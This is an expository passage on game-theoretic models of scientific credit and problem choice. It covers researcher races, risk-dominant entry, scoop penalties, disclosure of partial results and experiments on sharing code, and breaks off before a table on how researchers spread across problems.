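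When researchers are identical, changing the credit for each problem can always restore the optimal allocation. The proof sets the credits so that everyone has the same expected credit when each problem has its optimal number of researchers, and gives no credit for problems that nobody should work on. Anyone who then switches makes the problem they join more crowded than intended, so their expected credit falls. No other allocation is an equilibrium, because some problem would have too many people and another too few, and someone on the crowded one would gain by switching.

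Extreme favouritism towards certain researchers is also efficient in this model. If identical researchers are ranked in any order, and the highest-ranked person to solve a problem gets all the credit for it, each person can earn credit only by solving what the people ranked above them don't solve. The first chooses the problem with the highest expected value, the second chooses whatever adds most to that, and so on. Since each extra person on a problem adds less than the one before, these choices produce the greatest total expected value. But the person at the bottom of the ranking gets very little credit, and the model assumes that people with poor prospects of credit will keep working.

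### Where changing the credit fails

The proof for identical researchers doesn't carry over to researchers with different strengths. Suppose two problems are each worth 1. A senior researcher has a 90 percent chance of solving the first and a 40 percent chance of solving the second, while a junior researcher's chances are 50 and 10 percent. The expected value is highest, at 1, when the senior researcher takes the first problem and the junior researcher takes the second. If they choose for themselves, both take the first problem, and the expected value falls to 0.95.

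The senior researcher will stay on the first problem only if its credit is at least 42 percent of the second's. The junior researcher will choose the second problem only if that share is at most 36 percent, so no pair of credits satisfies both conditions. Giving the senior researcher all the credit whenever both solve the same problem leads them to work on different problems, because the junior researcher's expected credit is then 0.05 from the first problem and 0.1 from the second.

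A more general remedy is to make each researcher's reward equal to what they add to the expected total, given what everyone else is doing. Any move that benefits a researcher then benefits society by the same amount, so nobody gains by leaving the social optimum, however unequal the researchers are. But the field can still get stuck in a worse allocation that no single person can improve, as when Kitcher's chemists all stay on the first approach. The remedy also requires someone to estimate each person's contribution to problems that nobody has solved yet.

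Even with perfect estimates, the calculation may be too hard. As Carmon and colleagues report, Kleinberg and Oren showed that finding the best allocation is in general *NP-hard*, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) describes a similar difficulty in a related game, where a researcher's aptitude for a task separates into one factor for the researcher and another for the task. In that game, rewards that lead to the optimum always exist, but finding them is NP-hard. The bigger obstacle in practice is probably that thousands of referees, hiring committees and prize juries decide how much credit each problem earns, and none of them is trying to distribute researchers well across problems.

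Carmon and colleagues looked for a correction that needs no central authority, and based it on researchers' dislike of being beaten. Their model subtracts a *scoop penalty*, proportional to the problem's importance, from a researcher's credit when somebody else solves the problem the researcher was working on. In the example of ten researchers and one big problem, a penalty of 5 percent of the problem's value makes four researchers leave for smaller problems. This raises the total value from 10 to 14, out of a possible 19.

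They proved that when identical researchers each settle on one problem, a suitable penalty guarantees more than two-thirds of the greatest possible value, while the original game guarantees only half. In simulations with 50 identical researchers and 100 problems, the penalty brought the allocation close to the optimum. They couldn't prove that it helps when researchers differ, though it also improved results in their simulations of that case. The penalty makes crowded problems less attractive, so it helps when too many researchers work on a problem but could do harm when too few already do.

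All of these corrections move a fixed number of researchers among a fixed list of problems. Models from 2017 onwards drop this assumption. In Kleinberg and Oren's game, researchers cannot choose ordinary work over racing, so the game can show that one problem has too many researchers relative to another, but not that all the problems together have too many.

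## 2016: When researchers can stay out of the race

Bergstrom and colleagues let researchers do ordinary work instead of racing, an option that Kleinberg and Oren's game lacks. They took the memoryless race from the patent literature, made the competitors unequal, and had each one choose at the start whether to join.

The race starts when everyone learns that the problem exists and matters, as when AIDS appeared in the 1980s. A scientist who stays out gets a payoff of 0, which represents an ordinary career. Each racer's hazard rate is h/d, so if H is the total scientific capital of everyone who joins, the race lasts d/H on average, and a scientist with capital h wins with probability h/H. After subtracting the ordinary work given up and the entry cost, the expected payoff is

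V × h/H − hx × d/H − F = (V − xd) × h/H − F

The term xd is the ordinary work that the racers together can expect to give up. It is the same whoever races, because doubling the total capital doubles the loss per year but halves the length of the race. The racers in effect divide a fixed sum, V − xd, in proportion to their capital, and each gives up F for a share.

Until somebody wins, racing earns a scientist Vh/d − hx a year on average. This amount never changes, so if it is positive at the start, no racer has a reason to quit halfway. For the same reason, a scientist who was right to stay out at the start has no reason to join later unless a racer leaves.

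Bergstrom and colleagues support the assumption of a constant hazard rate by citing Huber, who found that scientists' papers and inventors' patents are spread over their careers as exponential waiting times would predict. This support is only indirect, because a career covers many problems, most of them easier than the famous ones.

### Two possible races for the same prize

In their example, somebody finds a sequence of Stone Age symbols in an Australian cave, and three paleolinguists could try to decode it. Alice is a renowned scholar with capital 10, Bob is in mid-career with capital 5, and Carol is just starting out with capital 4. The prize is 20, the difficulty is 5, the opportunity cost is 1 per unit of capital per year, and entry costs 4. The prize minus the opportunity cost times the difficulty (V − xd) is therefore 15, and a scientist needs at least 4/15 of the racers' total capital,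 or 27 percent, to make a profit.

If Alice and Bob race, the mean wait is four months. Bob's one-in-three chance of the prize is worth 6.67 on average. He gives up ordinary work worth 1.67 and pays 4 to enter, so his expected gain is 1. The table gives the payoffs for each pair, with what the third person would get by joining them in brackets.

| Already racing | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
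| Alice and Bob | 6 | 1 | (−0.84) |
| Alice and Carol | 6.71 | (−0.05) | 0.29 |
| Bob and Carol | (3.89) | 4.33 | 2.67 |

The first two pairs are equilibria, because both racers gain and the third person would lose by joining. The third pair is not, because Alice would join. This ambiguity didn't arise in the early patent-race models, since their firms were identical and it made no difference which of them entered.

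To choose between the equilibria, Bergstrom and colleagues use *risk dominance*, a criterion that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in 1988. It compares what players would lose by acting as if they were in the other equilibrium. Alice gains by racing whatever the others do, so only Bob's and Carol's losses matter. In the equilibrium where Alice and Bob race, Bob would lose 1 by staying out and Carol would lose 0.84 by joining. In the one where Alice and Carol race, Carol would lose 0.29 by staying out and Bob would lose 0.05 by joining. Multiplying the two losses gives 0.84 for the first equilibrium and 0.015 for the second. The first product is 56 times as large, so Alice and Bob's race is risk-dominant.

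The products are easier to understand through what Bob and Carol would need to believe. Bob should join unless he is more than 95 percent sure that Carol will. Carol should join only if she thinks Bob's chance of joining is below about 25 percent. If neither knows what the other will do, Bob will probably join and Carol will probably stay out. Bergstrom, Foster and Song's slides for a talk, *Why scientists chase big problems (and why it matters)* (2016), describe the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one with the largest "basin of attraction", meaning the widest range of starting beliefs leads to it.

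The argument depends on Bob and Carol choosing at the same time. If Bob can see that Carol has already started and paid her entry cost, he does better to stay out. Joining wouldn't scare her off, because racing now earns her 12 a year more than her ordinary work would, however many rivals she has.

Carol's chance of taking Bob's place also depends on the exact size of the prize. If the prize were below 19, she would lose money by racing against Alice. If it were above 20.2, Bob would gain by joining even if both women were already racing.

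### Do the strongest always enter?

The result holds for any number of scientists. Those who race are the scientists with the most capital, counted down the ranking for as long as each new entrant has at least F/(V − xd) of the total capital, including their own. Bergstrom and colleagues prove that these scientists form the only risk-dominant equilibrium, provided that no two scientists have the same capital and that the problem is worth entering for someone who would race alone. To compare two equilibria when there are more than two players, they add up the losses of everyone who would race in one but not in the other.

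In the example, every racer needs at least 27 percent of the total capital, so at most three people can race, even if a thousand could work on the symbols. A very strong scientist reduces the number further. If Alice's capital were 14 instead of 10, Bob's share would fall to 26 percent and she would race alone.

A strong scientist may also have more to give up. The basic model allows for this only in part, since Alice gives up twice as much ordinary work a year as Bob but has twice his capital. Bergstrom and colleagues then let the opportunity cost per unit of capital differ between scientists, and prove that the strongest still enter if two conditions hold:

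- As capital increases, the yearly value of a scientist's ordinary work, hx, rises at a steady or slowing rate.
- Between the two weakest entrants, each extra unit of capital adds less than V/d to that yearly value. A unit of capital earns V/d a year in expected prize money, so the stronger of the two gains more from racing than she gives up.

If someone with no capital produces nothing, the first condition implies that a unit of capital is worth no more in a strong scientist's ordinary work than in a weak one's. That may be true of a laboratory that doubles its staff and publishes less than twice as much. But it is false for a star scientist whose ordinary work is exceptionally good, which is where we would most expect the result to fail.

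It can fail if, for example, Alice's ordinary work is worth 3 per unit of capital, or 30 a year, while Bob's and Carol's is still worth 1 per unit. Alice would then lose 0.67 by racing against Bob and 0.43 by racing against Carol. In the only equilibrium, Bob and Carol race while Alice, the best paleolinguist of the three, carries on with her usual work.

### How many racers society would choose

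Bergstrom and colleagues assume that a solution brings society the same benefit every year after it is found. Economists of science, following Dasgupta and David, had often treated a discovery as a single addition to the stock of knowledge and ignored its date. Bergstrom and colleagues object that most results in basic science keep producing benefits, so it matters when they arrive.

Let S be the value of all these benefits on the day of the solution, which is the yearly benefit divided by r. Seen from the start of the race, society can expect to receive H/(H + rd) of that value. The racers give up ordinary work worth Hx a year until the solution arrives, and this loss has a present value of xd × H/(H + rd). With n racers, the value to society is therefore

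(S − xd) × H/(H + rd) − nF

For any given number of racers, this is highest when they are the strongest scientists available. The social optimum and the risk-dominant equilibrium therefore both include scientists in order of strength, and can differ only in how many they include. Each additional scientist adds less than the one before, so society should stop when the next one would add less than the entry cost.

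Suppose r is 0.1 and society's costs are the same as the scientists' own. Society can expect 95.2 percent of (S − 5) if Alice works alone, 96.8 percent if Bob joins her and 97.4 percent if all three race. Bob adds 1.54 percentage points, which is worth his entry cost of 4 only if S is more than about 265. Carol adds 0.66 points, so her entry is worthwhile only if S is more than about 610.

Alice and Bob enter whatever S is, because their decisions depend only on the prize. If the solution is worth less than 265 to society, there is over-supply. Between 265 and 610 the number of racers is right, and above 610 there is under-supply.

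The two entry conditions differ in a revealing way. For a scientist with capital h whose entry would bring the total to H, they are

scientist: (V − xd) × h/H ≥ F

society: (S − xd) × h/H × H/(H + rd) × rd/(H − h + rd) ≥ F

Both contain the scientist's chance of winning, h/H. Society's version multiplies this chance by a discount for the wait, which is close to 1 here, and by the fraction r/(rivals' hazard rate + r). The planner's calculation differed from the racers' by the same fraction in Loury's model. For Bob it is only 1/21, because Alice would probably have solved the problem soon anyway.

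The next table shows that the two conditions depend differently on a problem's importance. The middle column gives the prizes at which each group enters in the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the last column gives the values of S at which society would want that group to enter.

| Racers | Prize (V) | Value to society (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 9 to 17 | 9 to 265 |
| Alice and Bob | 17 to 24 | 265 to 610 |
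| Alice, Bob and Carol | over 24 | over 610 |

Raising the prize from 9 to 24 is enough to bring in all three racers. Three is the right number only if the solution is worth more than 25 times the larger prize.

The two errors also differ in size. If S is 20, the same as the prize, society loses 3.8 out of a possible 10.3 when Bob enters. The loss from one racer too many can never exceed the entry cost of 4, because an extra racer always brings the solution a little closer. There is no upper limit on the loss from having one too few, and if S is 10,000, society loses 62 when Carol stays out.

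As in Loury's model, over-supply is less likely on a hard problem. Suppose the symbols are 20 times as hard to decode, so that Alice alone would need ten years on average. Suppose also that the opportunity cost is 0.05 instead of 1, which keeps the total loss of ordinary work at 5. The scientists' payoffs are the same as before, so Alice and Bob still enter. But now Bob's entry is worthwhile if S is more than 45, and Carol's if S is more than about 78. A solution worth 100 therefore attracts too many researchers if the problem is easy and too few if it is hard.

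Grants are one way to change the number of racers. If a funder paid 1 of the entry cost of 4, Carol would join Alice and Bob, since the remaining 3 is less than the 3.16 she can afford. In the original example, the grant would be worthwhile only if S were above 610, because society still bears the full cost of her entry.

Strong scientists' decisions to stay out can also be good for society. If Alice's ordinary work is worth 30 a year to society as well as to her, society is better off when she stays out unless S is more than about 322.

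### What patience changes

In the basic model, society discounts the future but the scientists do not. Bergstrom and colleagues say that they will relax this assumption, and warn that differences in patience among scientists could make a good allocation harder to achieve. They go on to work out only the case of unequal opportunity costs. Private discounting is a short extension of their model. If a scientist discounts both the prize and the ordinary work she gives up at a rate of ρ, her payoff becomes

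(V − xd) × h/(H + ρd) − F

The only change is the added ρd, so impatience has the same effect on her payoff as another rival with capital ρd. At a discount rate of 10 percent, this imaginary rival has capital of 0.5, and the same two equilibria remain. At 100 percent, it has capital of 5, as much as Bob has. Bob would then lose 0.25 by entering, so Alice races alone. His decision changes at a discount rate of 75 percent.

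Few people discount their future that heavily, but the formula also applies to someone who may have to leave the field. A postdoctoral researcher whose job could end at any time and will last a year on average should decide as if ρ were 1, even if she would not otherwise discount her future at all.

Ordinary impatience is enough to keep researchers away from hard problems. If Alice alone would need ten years, a discount rate of 10 percent has the same effect on Bob as adding a rival with capital of 10. Bob would lose 1 by entering, so he stays out. If society also discounts at 10 percent, his entry would benefit society whenever S is above 45. Scientists who are as patient as society can therefore still put too little effort into a hard problem if the prize is well below the value of the solution.

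Unequal patience can also keep out a stronger scientist. Suppose that in the original example Bob's discount rate is 100 percent and the other two don't discount at all. Alice and Carol then race, because Carol gains 0.29 by entering while Bob would lose. So the rule that the strongest enter holds only if the scientists are about equally patient or the stronger ones are more patient.

Lowering society's own discount rate from 10 to 2 percent has two effects. It reduces the loss from waiting, so the value of S above which Bob's entry is justified rises from 265 to about 1,225. But it also makes a permanent benefit more valuable. Measured as a benefit per year, the threshold changes little, from 26.5 to 24.5. Bob brings the solution forward by two months on average, so even a society that barely discounts would pay 4 for his entry if the benefit were more than about 24 a year.

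The earlier finding that races are more wasteful for a patient society assumes that the solution's value on arrival is fixed. It doesn't carry over to a discovery that brings the same benefit every year for ever.

### When people misjudge their chances

Everyone in the model knows everyone's scientific capital. In the example, small errors about capital would not change the decisions, but large ones would. Carol would enter if she thought her capital was 5.5 or more instead of 4, and Bob would stay out if he thought his was less than 3.6 instead of 5. In *Overconfidence, underconfidence, and entry in contests*, Bansah, Neilson and Lee (2024) also derive, from the theory of contests, that overconfident people tend to enter and underconfident people tend to stay out.

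*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports an experiment on this question. It compared markets in which entrants' profits depended on a random ranking with markets in which they depended on a ranking by skill. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, more people entered when skill mattered. The entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 a round with random ranks and −$1.56 with skill-based ranks. However, most sessions had only male participants, and later experiments with both men and women failed to reproduce the main finding.

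Overconfidence may also depend on how hard the task is. Cain, Moore and Haran (2013), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, gave 160 people an easy quiz and a difficult quiz, then asked each to choose one to compete on. A participant's chance of the prize depended on their rank among those who chose the same quiz. Two-thirds chose the easy quiz, although they had predicted that it would be more crowded. Their expected winnings averaged $2.52, compared with $5.09 for those who chose the difficult one, and 74 of the 107 would have done better to switch.

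On the difficult quiz, participants on average underestimated how they compared with others. If this carries over to research, good researchers may be too quick to assume that others are better placed to solve a famous problem. The parallel is loose, because participants had to enter one contest or the other, while researchers can stay out of a race. Participants had also just taken both quizzes, and researchers have no similarly quick way to test how well they would do on an unsolved conjecture.

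Even people who know their chances may respond to them in ways the model leaves out. In *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets*, Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni (2022) put students in groups of 14 and had each choose repeatedly between a safe 45 points and entering a market. The market was worth 100 points in total with one entrant, 155 with three and 200 with six. In one version the entrants shared the total equally, and in the other a random draw gave all of it to one of them. An entrant's expected payoff was the same in both versions, and if the students had cared only about that, an average of between 3 and 3.8 per group would have entered.

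On average, 4.39 participants entered when entrants shared the money, and 6.08 entered when one person took everything. Risk aversion would predict the opposite. Laferrière and colleagues tested whether participants underestimated how many others would enter, believed they could influence the draw or simply enjoyed winning, and found no support for any of these explanations. The choices were consistent with participants giving too much weight to small chances of a large payoff.

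The extra entry reduced each group's earnings. A second entrant added only 30 points to the market and gave up 45 by entering, so each group would have earned the most with a single entrant. It would have earned 685 points a round that way, compared with 650 with three entrants and 560 with six.

If researchers behave as the students did, a winner-take-all prize attracts more of them than the payoff formula predicts, which makes over-supply more likely. But the students earned about $37 each for the whole session, and someone considering giving up several years of a career may be more cautious.

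The model also assumes that everyone knows how hard the problem is. Bergstrom and colleagues leave uncertainty about difficulty for later work, but we can adapt the example to show why it matters. Suppose d is equally likely to be 5 or 40. Racing is worthwhile if d is 5, but if it is 40, each unit of capital earns an expected 0.5 a year in prize money and forgoes 1. Alice can still expect to gain 0.27 by starting alone, because she can stop if the problem starts to look hard. After about a year without success, the chance that d is 5 has fallen to one in seven, and she should stop.

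She has about a 45 percent chance of abandoning the problem unsolved. Bob won't join her at the start. In this version, others have good reason to stay away when strong people have tried and failed, even though nobody's ability has changed.

### Effort, other problems and rewards for losers

Each scientist in the model either commits all of her capital or stays out. As long as a racer's payoff before the entry cost rises with her own capital, she would commit all of it even if she could commit only part. The restriction matters more if she can buy extra capital, for example by hiring an assistant away from ordinary research.

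When Alice and Bob are racing, a small addition of capital is worth 0.67 per unit to Bob and 0.33 to Alice, before subtracting the cost of hiring. Bob gains more because Alice, the larger racer, has more chance of winning for him to take. The benefit to society is about 0.0021 × (S − 5) per unit, whoever hires the assistant. If S is between 165 and 325, this is more than Alice gains and less than Bob gains, so she has too little reason to hire and he has too much. The two problems can't occur together in models with identical racers, such as Whitmeyer's.

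Researchers can also respond to competition by taking more risk. Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, model researchers who choose between safe projects and risky ones that are more valuable if they succeed. A sound result earns a payoff of 1 in an ordinary journal, and the most valuable results earn a premium by appearing in an elite journal. If the elite journal rejects a sound result, the researcher still earns 1, and so loses less than someone beaten in a race.

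Suppose there are many researchers and the elite journal has room for papers from a quarter of them. If the premium is 1, half of the researchers compete for it, with projects that have a 50 percent chance of success. If it is 2, three-quarters compete, with projects that have a one-in-three chance. In both cases, a competitor expects to earn 1, the same as someone who plays safe. Raising the premium draws in more people and makes them take more risk without making any of them better off, until it reaches 3 and everyone competes.

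Gross and Bergstrom also consider two researchers of unequal skill who must both compete, and find that the more skilled one tends to take the bigger risk. This fits the earlier prediction that the strongest scientists will attempt the big problems. In their model, however, researchers work on separate projects, so one researcher's success doesn't make a rival's work redundant.

The 2016 model has only one famous problem. If Bob could expect to gain more than 1 from another problem, he would leave the symbols to Alice, and Carol would take his place. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that when there are many problems, competition puts too many resources into those with the highest returns.

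The model also gives losers nothing, though real losers often keep some of the credit. Suppose each loser receives L, and the winner still gets V. The payoff becomes

(V − L − xd) × h/H + L − F

Carol now joins Alice and Bob if L is at least 1.07, about 5 percent of the prize. If the payments to the two losers must come out of the original prize of 20, she joins once each loser gets about 2.3 and the winner 15.4. Either arrangement helps the weakest racers most, because they are the most likely to lose.

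In Doraszelski's model, paying the loser could reduce excessive effort, but the number of firms was fixed at two. When researchers can choose whether to enter, the same payment can also attract another entrant, so sharing credit more generously may add people to a race that already has too many.

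## 2016 to 2017: Whether publishing partial results speeds the solution

Researchers usually solve a large problem in steps, and whoever publishes a step keeps the credit for it even if somebody else finishes the problem. But publishing also lets rivals start on the next step at once. A researcher who withholds a result gets a head start on the next step, but somebody else may publish the same result first.

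Boyer (2014), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, gives the laser as an example. By the summer of 1958, the physicists Schawlow and Townes had worked out how a laser could function but hadn't built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent just in time, as Gould filed a similar application the following March. But their paper set off a race among American laboratories to build the device and gave their competitors crucial help. Maiman won the race in May 1960.

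### How much credit a step needs

Boyer models a race between two equally able scientists who must complete a chain of steps in order. Research costs nothing and neither scientist can leave, so their only decision is when to publish. If all the steps are equally hard and earn equal credit, a scientist does better by publishing each one immediately than by saving everything for the end.

Suppose a problem has two steps, each worth 10 units of credit. One scientist has just solved the first, and her rival publishes whatever he finds. If she publishes, she gets 10 and an even chance of another 10, or 15 on average. If she hides the result, she has an even chance of finishing the second step first and collecting 20. Otherwise her rival publishes the first step, and she is left with an even chance of 10 for the second. Hiding is worth 12.5 on average, so she does better to publish. If the second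 step is worth 30, however, publishing brings 25 and hiding brings 27.5. The two choices are equal when the second step is worth twice as much as the first. Boyer also finds that hiding is better if the steps earn equal credit but the second is less than half as hard.

Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy published a more general rule in 2014, and set it out at greater length in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*. It allows for any number of researchers with different abilities. Consider a researcher with capital h who has secretly solved step 1, in a field with total capital H. Her rivals solve that step at a combined rate of (H − h)/d₁, and if they do, she loses its credit, V₁. In return, she may finish step 2 before anyone else can start it, which happens at a rate of h/d₂. This would make the credit for step 2 certain, when she would otherwise have had only a chance of h/H, so she would gain V₂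 × (H − h)/H. She should publish immediately if the expected loss from hiding is at least as large as the expected gain, which simplifies to

V₁/d₁ ≥ (h/H) × V₂/d₂

With two equal researchers, h/H is one half, and the rule gives Boyer's factor of two. With ten equal researchers, the second step can carry up to ten times as much credit relative to its difficulty as the first before anyone hides the first, because one of the nine rivals will probably solve the first step soon. A researcher with 90 percent of the total capital will hide the first step if the second carries just over 1.1 times as much credit relative to its difficulty. The strongest researchers therefore have the most reason to hide a partial result, and they are also the most likely to have one.

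Secrecy wastes the most time when a project has many steps. Suppose ten equally skilled researchers work on a project with 50 steps, and each needs a month on average for a step. If they share everything, they finish in five months. If only the last step earns credit, they all hide their progress, and the fastest needs about 40 months.

A funder could prevent this by giving credit in proportion to difficulty, even without exact estimates. With two equal researchers, the rule still works if every estimate is wrong by up to a third. It also helps if some researchers promise to share whatever happens. In the Polymath project, where mathematicians work on open problems in public online discussions, a core group committed to openness first and others followed.

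### Sharing out of self-interest

Merton called the expectation that scientists share their findings the *communist norm*, and in surveys more than 90 percent of scientists recognise it. Strevens compares it to a social contract, arguing that all scientists are better off if everyone shares, but that before the final discovery each would rather keep their own results secret. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replies that sharing is often in a scientist's own interest, so no contract is needed.

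Heesen's *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (2017) models scientists who can work at different speeds and can each publish or hide any step. He assumes that credit per year of expected work never rises from one step to a later one. He proves that sharing every step immediately is then the only equilibrium, and that anyone who departs from it alone loses credit. His assumption is stricter than the rule above, which lets credit rise somewhat but does not rule out other equilibria in which people hide results.

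In one of his examples, two steps earn 16 units of credit each, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both share their results, the faster one can expect 24 units and the slower one 8. If only the slower one hides her results, her expected credit falls to 5.75, and the difference goes to her rival.

In another example, the two scientists are equally fast, and both can do the second step three times as quickly as the first. A scientist who hides the first step from a rival who shares can expect 17 units of credit instead of 16. Both therefore hide it, so each can again expect only 16, and the solution takes 19 percent longer than if both had shared.

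Heesen accepts that his assumption can fail, because whoever completes the last step may get an unusually large share of the credit. This is probably common with famous problems, so his argument is weakest there. The argument also covers only results big enough to publish. Scientists share raw data and details of their methods much less readily, and Heesen suggests giving credit for those too.

Heesen proposes a way to test his explanation against Strevens's. If sharing is a contract between competitors, a scientist's direct competitors should complain most when she hides a result. In Heesen's model, her secrecy benefits them, so the complaints should come from people working on neighbouring problems. The history fits his account but doesn't prove it. In 1610 Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram, which established his priority without helping his rivals. The norm of open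 publication took hold only after the first scientific journals appeared in 1665.

### When people can leave between stages

These models keep everyone in the race until the end, so sharing can only speed it up. Bergstrom and colleagues extended their entry model to problems with several stages and let each scientist decide before each stage whether to join. A published result may then help a rival but also remove the rival's reason to continue. Economists had already studied such exits in company research. Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* analyses a leading firm that can disclose a result to make its competitor give up. In the 2016 model, by contrast, scientists publish for the credit, and a rival's exit is a side effect.

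In their example, a bacterium that lives in songbirds begins to infect ducks and geese. Two microbiologists, Daniela with capital 10 and Elton with capital 6, could find out how. They must first sequence genomes to identify the mutations responsible and then work out the biochemical mechanism. The first stage earns 60 and the second 30. Both stages have a difficulty of 15, and the opportunity cost is 1 per unit of capital per year. Entry costs 1 for the first stage and 6 for the second.

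If they can publish the first stage separately, each stage is a race of its own. Both enter the first, where Daniela can expect to gain 27.1 and Elton 15.9. In the second, the prize minus the expected loss of ordinary work is 15. Elton's share of that would be 5.6, which is less than the entry cost, so he leaves and Daniela finishes alone. His departure lengthens the mean wait for the full solution from 1.88 years to 2.44. He would stay if entry to the second stage cost 5.

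Now suppose only the complete solution can earn credit. Each scientist has to pay 7 to enter, and the winner gets 90. Elton has a 32 percent chance of winning and an expected gain of 7.6, so he enters. He stays in the race because he can't collect credit for the first stage without finishing the second. The mean wait for the solution is 2.31 years, about six weeks shorter than with publication. Both scientists would still prefer to publish, which would raise Elton's expected gain from 7.6 to 15.9 and Daniela's from 31.4 to 36.1.

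Bergstrom and colleagues then compare the value to society of publishing and not publishing partial results, assuming the solution brings a benefit of 100 a year and society discounts at 50 percent a year. They report a value of 51.03 with publication and 55.28 without it, and conclude that publishing partial results can do harm. However, their stated parameters give the opposite ranking. The last column of the table covers a third case, in which the scientists publish but 2 units of credit move from the first stage to the second.

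| | Publication | No publication | Publication, with prizes of 58 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works on the second stage | Daniela | Both | Both |
| Mean wait in years | 2.44 | 2.31 | 1.88 |
| Discounted benefit | 77.8 | 78.8 | 92.7 |
| Discounted loss of ordinary work | 16.0 | 19.4 | 17.2 |
| Entry costs | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Value to society | 53.8 | 45.5 | 61.5 |

The two reported values can be reproduced only by counting the lost ordinary work differently for each. The calculation that gives 51.03 fails to discount the second stage's loss for the time that the first stage takes. The calculation that gives 55.28 treats the whole loss as a single payment on the day of the solution, which reduces it from 19.4 to 9.6. Using that second method for both arrangements would give 62.5 with publication, so publication would still be better.

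Secrecy is six weeks faster in this example, but the time saved is worth less than Elton's cost of entering the second stage and the time both scientists may spend on work the other has already done. Secrecy becomes better for society only if the solution's benefit is more than about 906 a year, nine times the value in the example. Leaving out entry costs lowers that threshold to 324. Publication can therefore do harm when a solution is worth far more to society than the credit it earns.

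Even then, shifting credit between the stages may work better than secrecy. Moving 2 units of credit to the second stage is enough to keep Elton in the race, and the solution then arrives sooner than under either original arrangement. Moving too much would tempt Daniela to hide the first result. If the total stays at 90, any second prize between 31 and 45 keeps both scientists racing and publishing, according to the condition Bergstrom and colleagues derive for immediate publication.

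Publication can also bring in people who would never attempt the whole problem. Suppose a third microbiologist has capital 3. If only the complete solution earned credit, she would lose 5.3 on average by entering, so she would stay out. With the original prizes and separate publication, she gains 6.1 by joining the first stage and then leaves with Elton. Her help shortens the mean wait to 2.29 years, so publication is now slightly faster than secrecy too. Publishing steps can therefore speed up or slow down a field, depending on how many people it attracts to the early stages and how many leave before the later ones.

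### An experiment with shared code

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the effect of sharing on 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a fast and accurate program for annotating genetic sequences. They had two weeks and could submit programs as often as they liked, seeing an automatic score each time.

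Boudreau and Lakhani divided the programmers at random into three groups of similar skill. In the secret group, nobody could see anyone else's code. In the sharing group, everyone could see each submission immediately. The third group worked in secret for a week and then shared everything. Each week the secret group's five best programmers split $1,000. In the sharing group, half of that money went to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

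| | Secret throughout | Shared from the second week | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing reduced participation, as Bergstrom and colleagues would expect. Those who took part also reported working less, an average of 10 hours against 14 in the secret group. Yet the sharing group produced the best program. Of its 33 active members, 30 looked at other people's code, opening an average of 34 programs each. They soon concentrated on the most promising approaches and improved them together, while many people in the secret group worked on approaches that scored badly.

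The experiment is good evidence that a group can lose a quarter of its participants and still do better because the rest can build on one another's work. But Boudreau and Lakhani ran each arrangement only once, so one exceptional programmer could account for much of the difference in the best score. The finding is somewhat more credible because the group that shared from the second week fell between the other two in both best score and participation. Participation may have been lower both because sharing changed how the prize money was divided and because some people decided not to submit after seeing how good the existing programs were.

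The task also suited sharing unusually well. Everyone in the group could see from an automatic score which ideas were working, and any improvement was useful. On an unsolved conjecture, nobody may know for years whether an approach can succeed, and researchers who quickly agree on one may have chosen one that fails. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that sharing always produces the better result. They expect the trade-off to apply more generally. Sharing would make it easier to build on existing work but reduce both participation and the variety of approaches.

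They also describe a case in which funders got scientists to share results immediately without relying on credit for each step. More than a thousand scientists in the Human Genome Project agreed to release their sequence data within 24 hours in return for stable, guaranteed funding. They were racing a private company, Celera, which restricted the use of its own results through patents and contracts. Guaranteed funding also pays for the later stages in advance, so a laboratory in Elton's position would have less reason to leave after the first one.

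## 2017 to 2025: Crowded problems and neglected ones

A researcher who joins a race has usually left another problem. In the entry model of Bergstrom and colleagues, that other work has a fixed value, so crowding on one problem doesn't affect the rest of the field. Hopenhayn and Squintani study the opposite extreme, in which a fixed pool of researchers must all work on something, so too many on one problem means too few on another.

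Kleinberg and Oren had also modelled researchers choosing among several problems, but their researchers chose only once. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's full model, researchers move to a new problem, at a cost, whenever someone solves the one they are working on. Everyone knows what each problem is worth, and the first to solve it receives that full value. Researchers are equally able, so everyone working on a problem has the same chance of solving it first.

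### Equal averages

The simplest case, with invented figures, has 100 researchers and two problems, worth 15 and 10. The first 50 researchers on either problem each add 1 percentage point to the chance of solving it, and any more add nothing.

With 50 people on each problem, those on the first can expect 0.15 each and those on the second 0.10. People therefore move to the first until it has 75. They then share a 50 percent chance of 15, which comes to 0.10 each, so nobody gains by moving. The expected value to society is 10, compared with 12.5 under an even split. The last 25 people to join the first problem add nothing there, and each would have added 0.10 on the second.

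Doubling both rewards wouldn't make anyone switch problems, but lowering the first reward to 10 would produce the even split. Adding 25 researchers would also help, because they would all choose the second problem, which offers each person 0.10 until it has 50 people. The second problem would then have enough researchers, though the first would still have 25 too many.

As in Kitcher's model, racers compare average returns, while a planner compares marginal ones. The race still distributes researchers correctly if the marginal return is the same fraction of the average on every problem. For example, if the chance of success rose with the square root of the number of researchers, one more person would always add half the average. But a chance of success can't exceed 100 percent, so each extra person must eventually add a smaller and smaller fraction of the average, and the most attractive problems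 end up with too many researchers.

Hopenhayn and Squintani prove that this happens in memoryless races. Suppose each researcher has a hazard rate of 0.01 a year on any problem, the discount rate is 5 percent, and nobody switches problems after one is solved. With m researchers on a problem worth z, each can expect z/(m + 5), and researchers spread out until this is equal across problems. A planner would instead equalise 5z/(m + 5)², the expected value that one more researcher would add. The table shows how 69 researchers would divide themselves among three problems.

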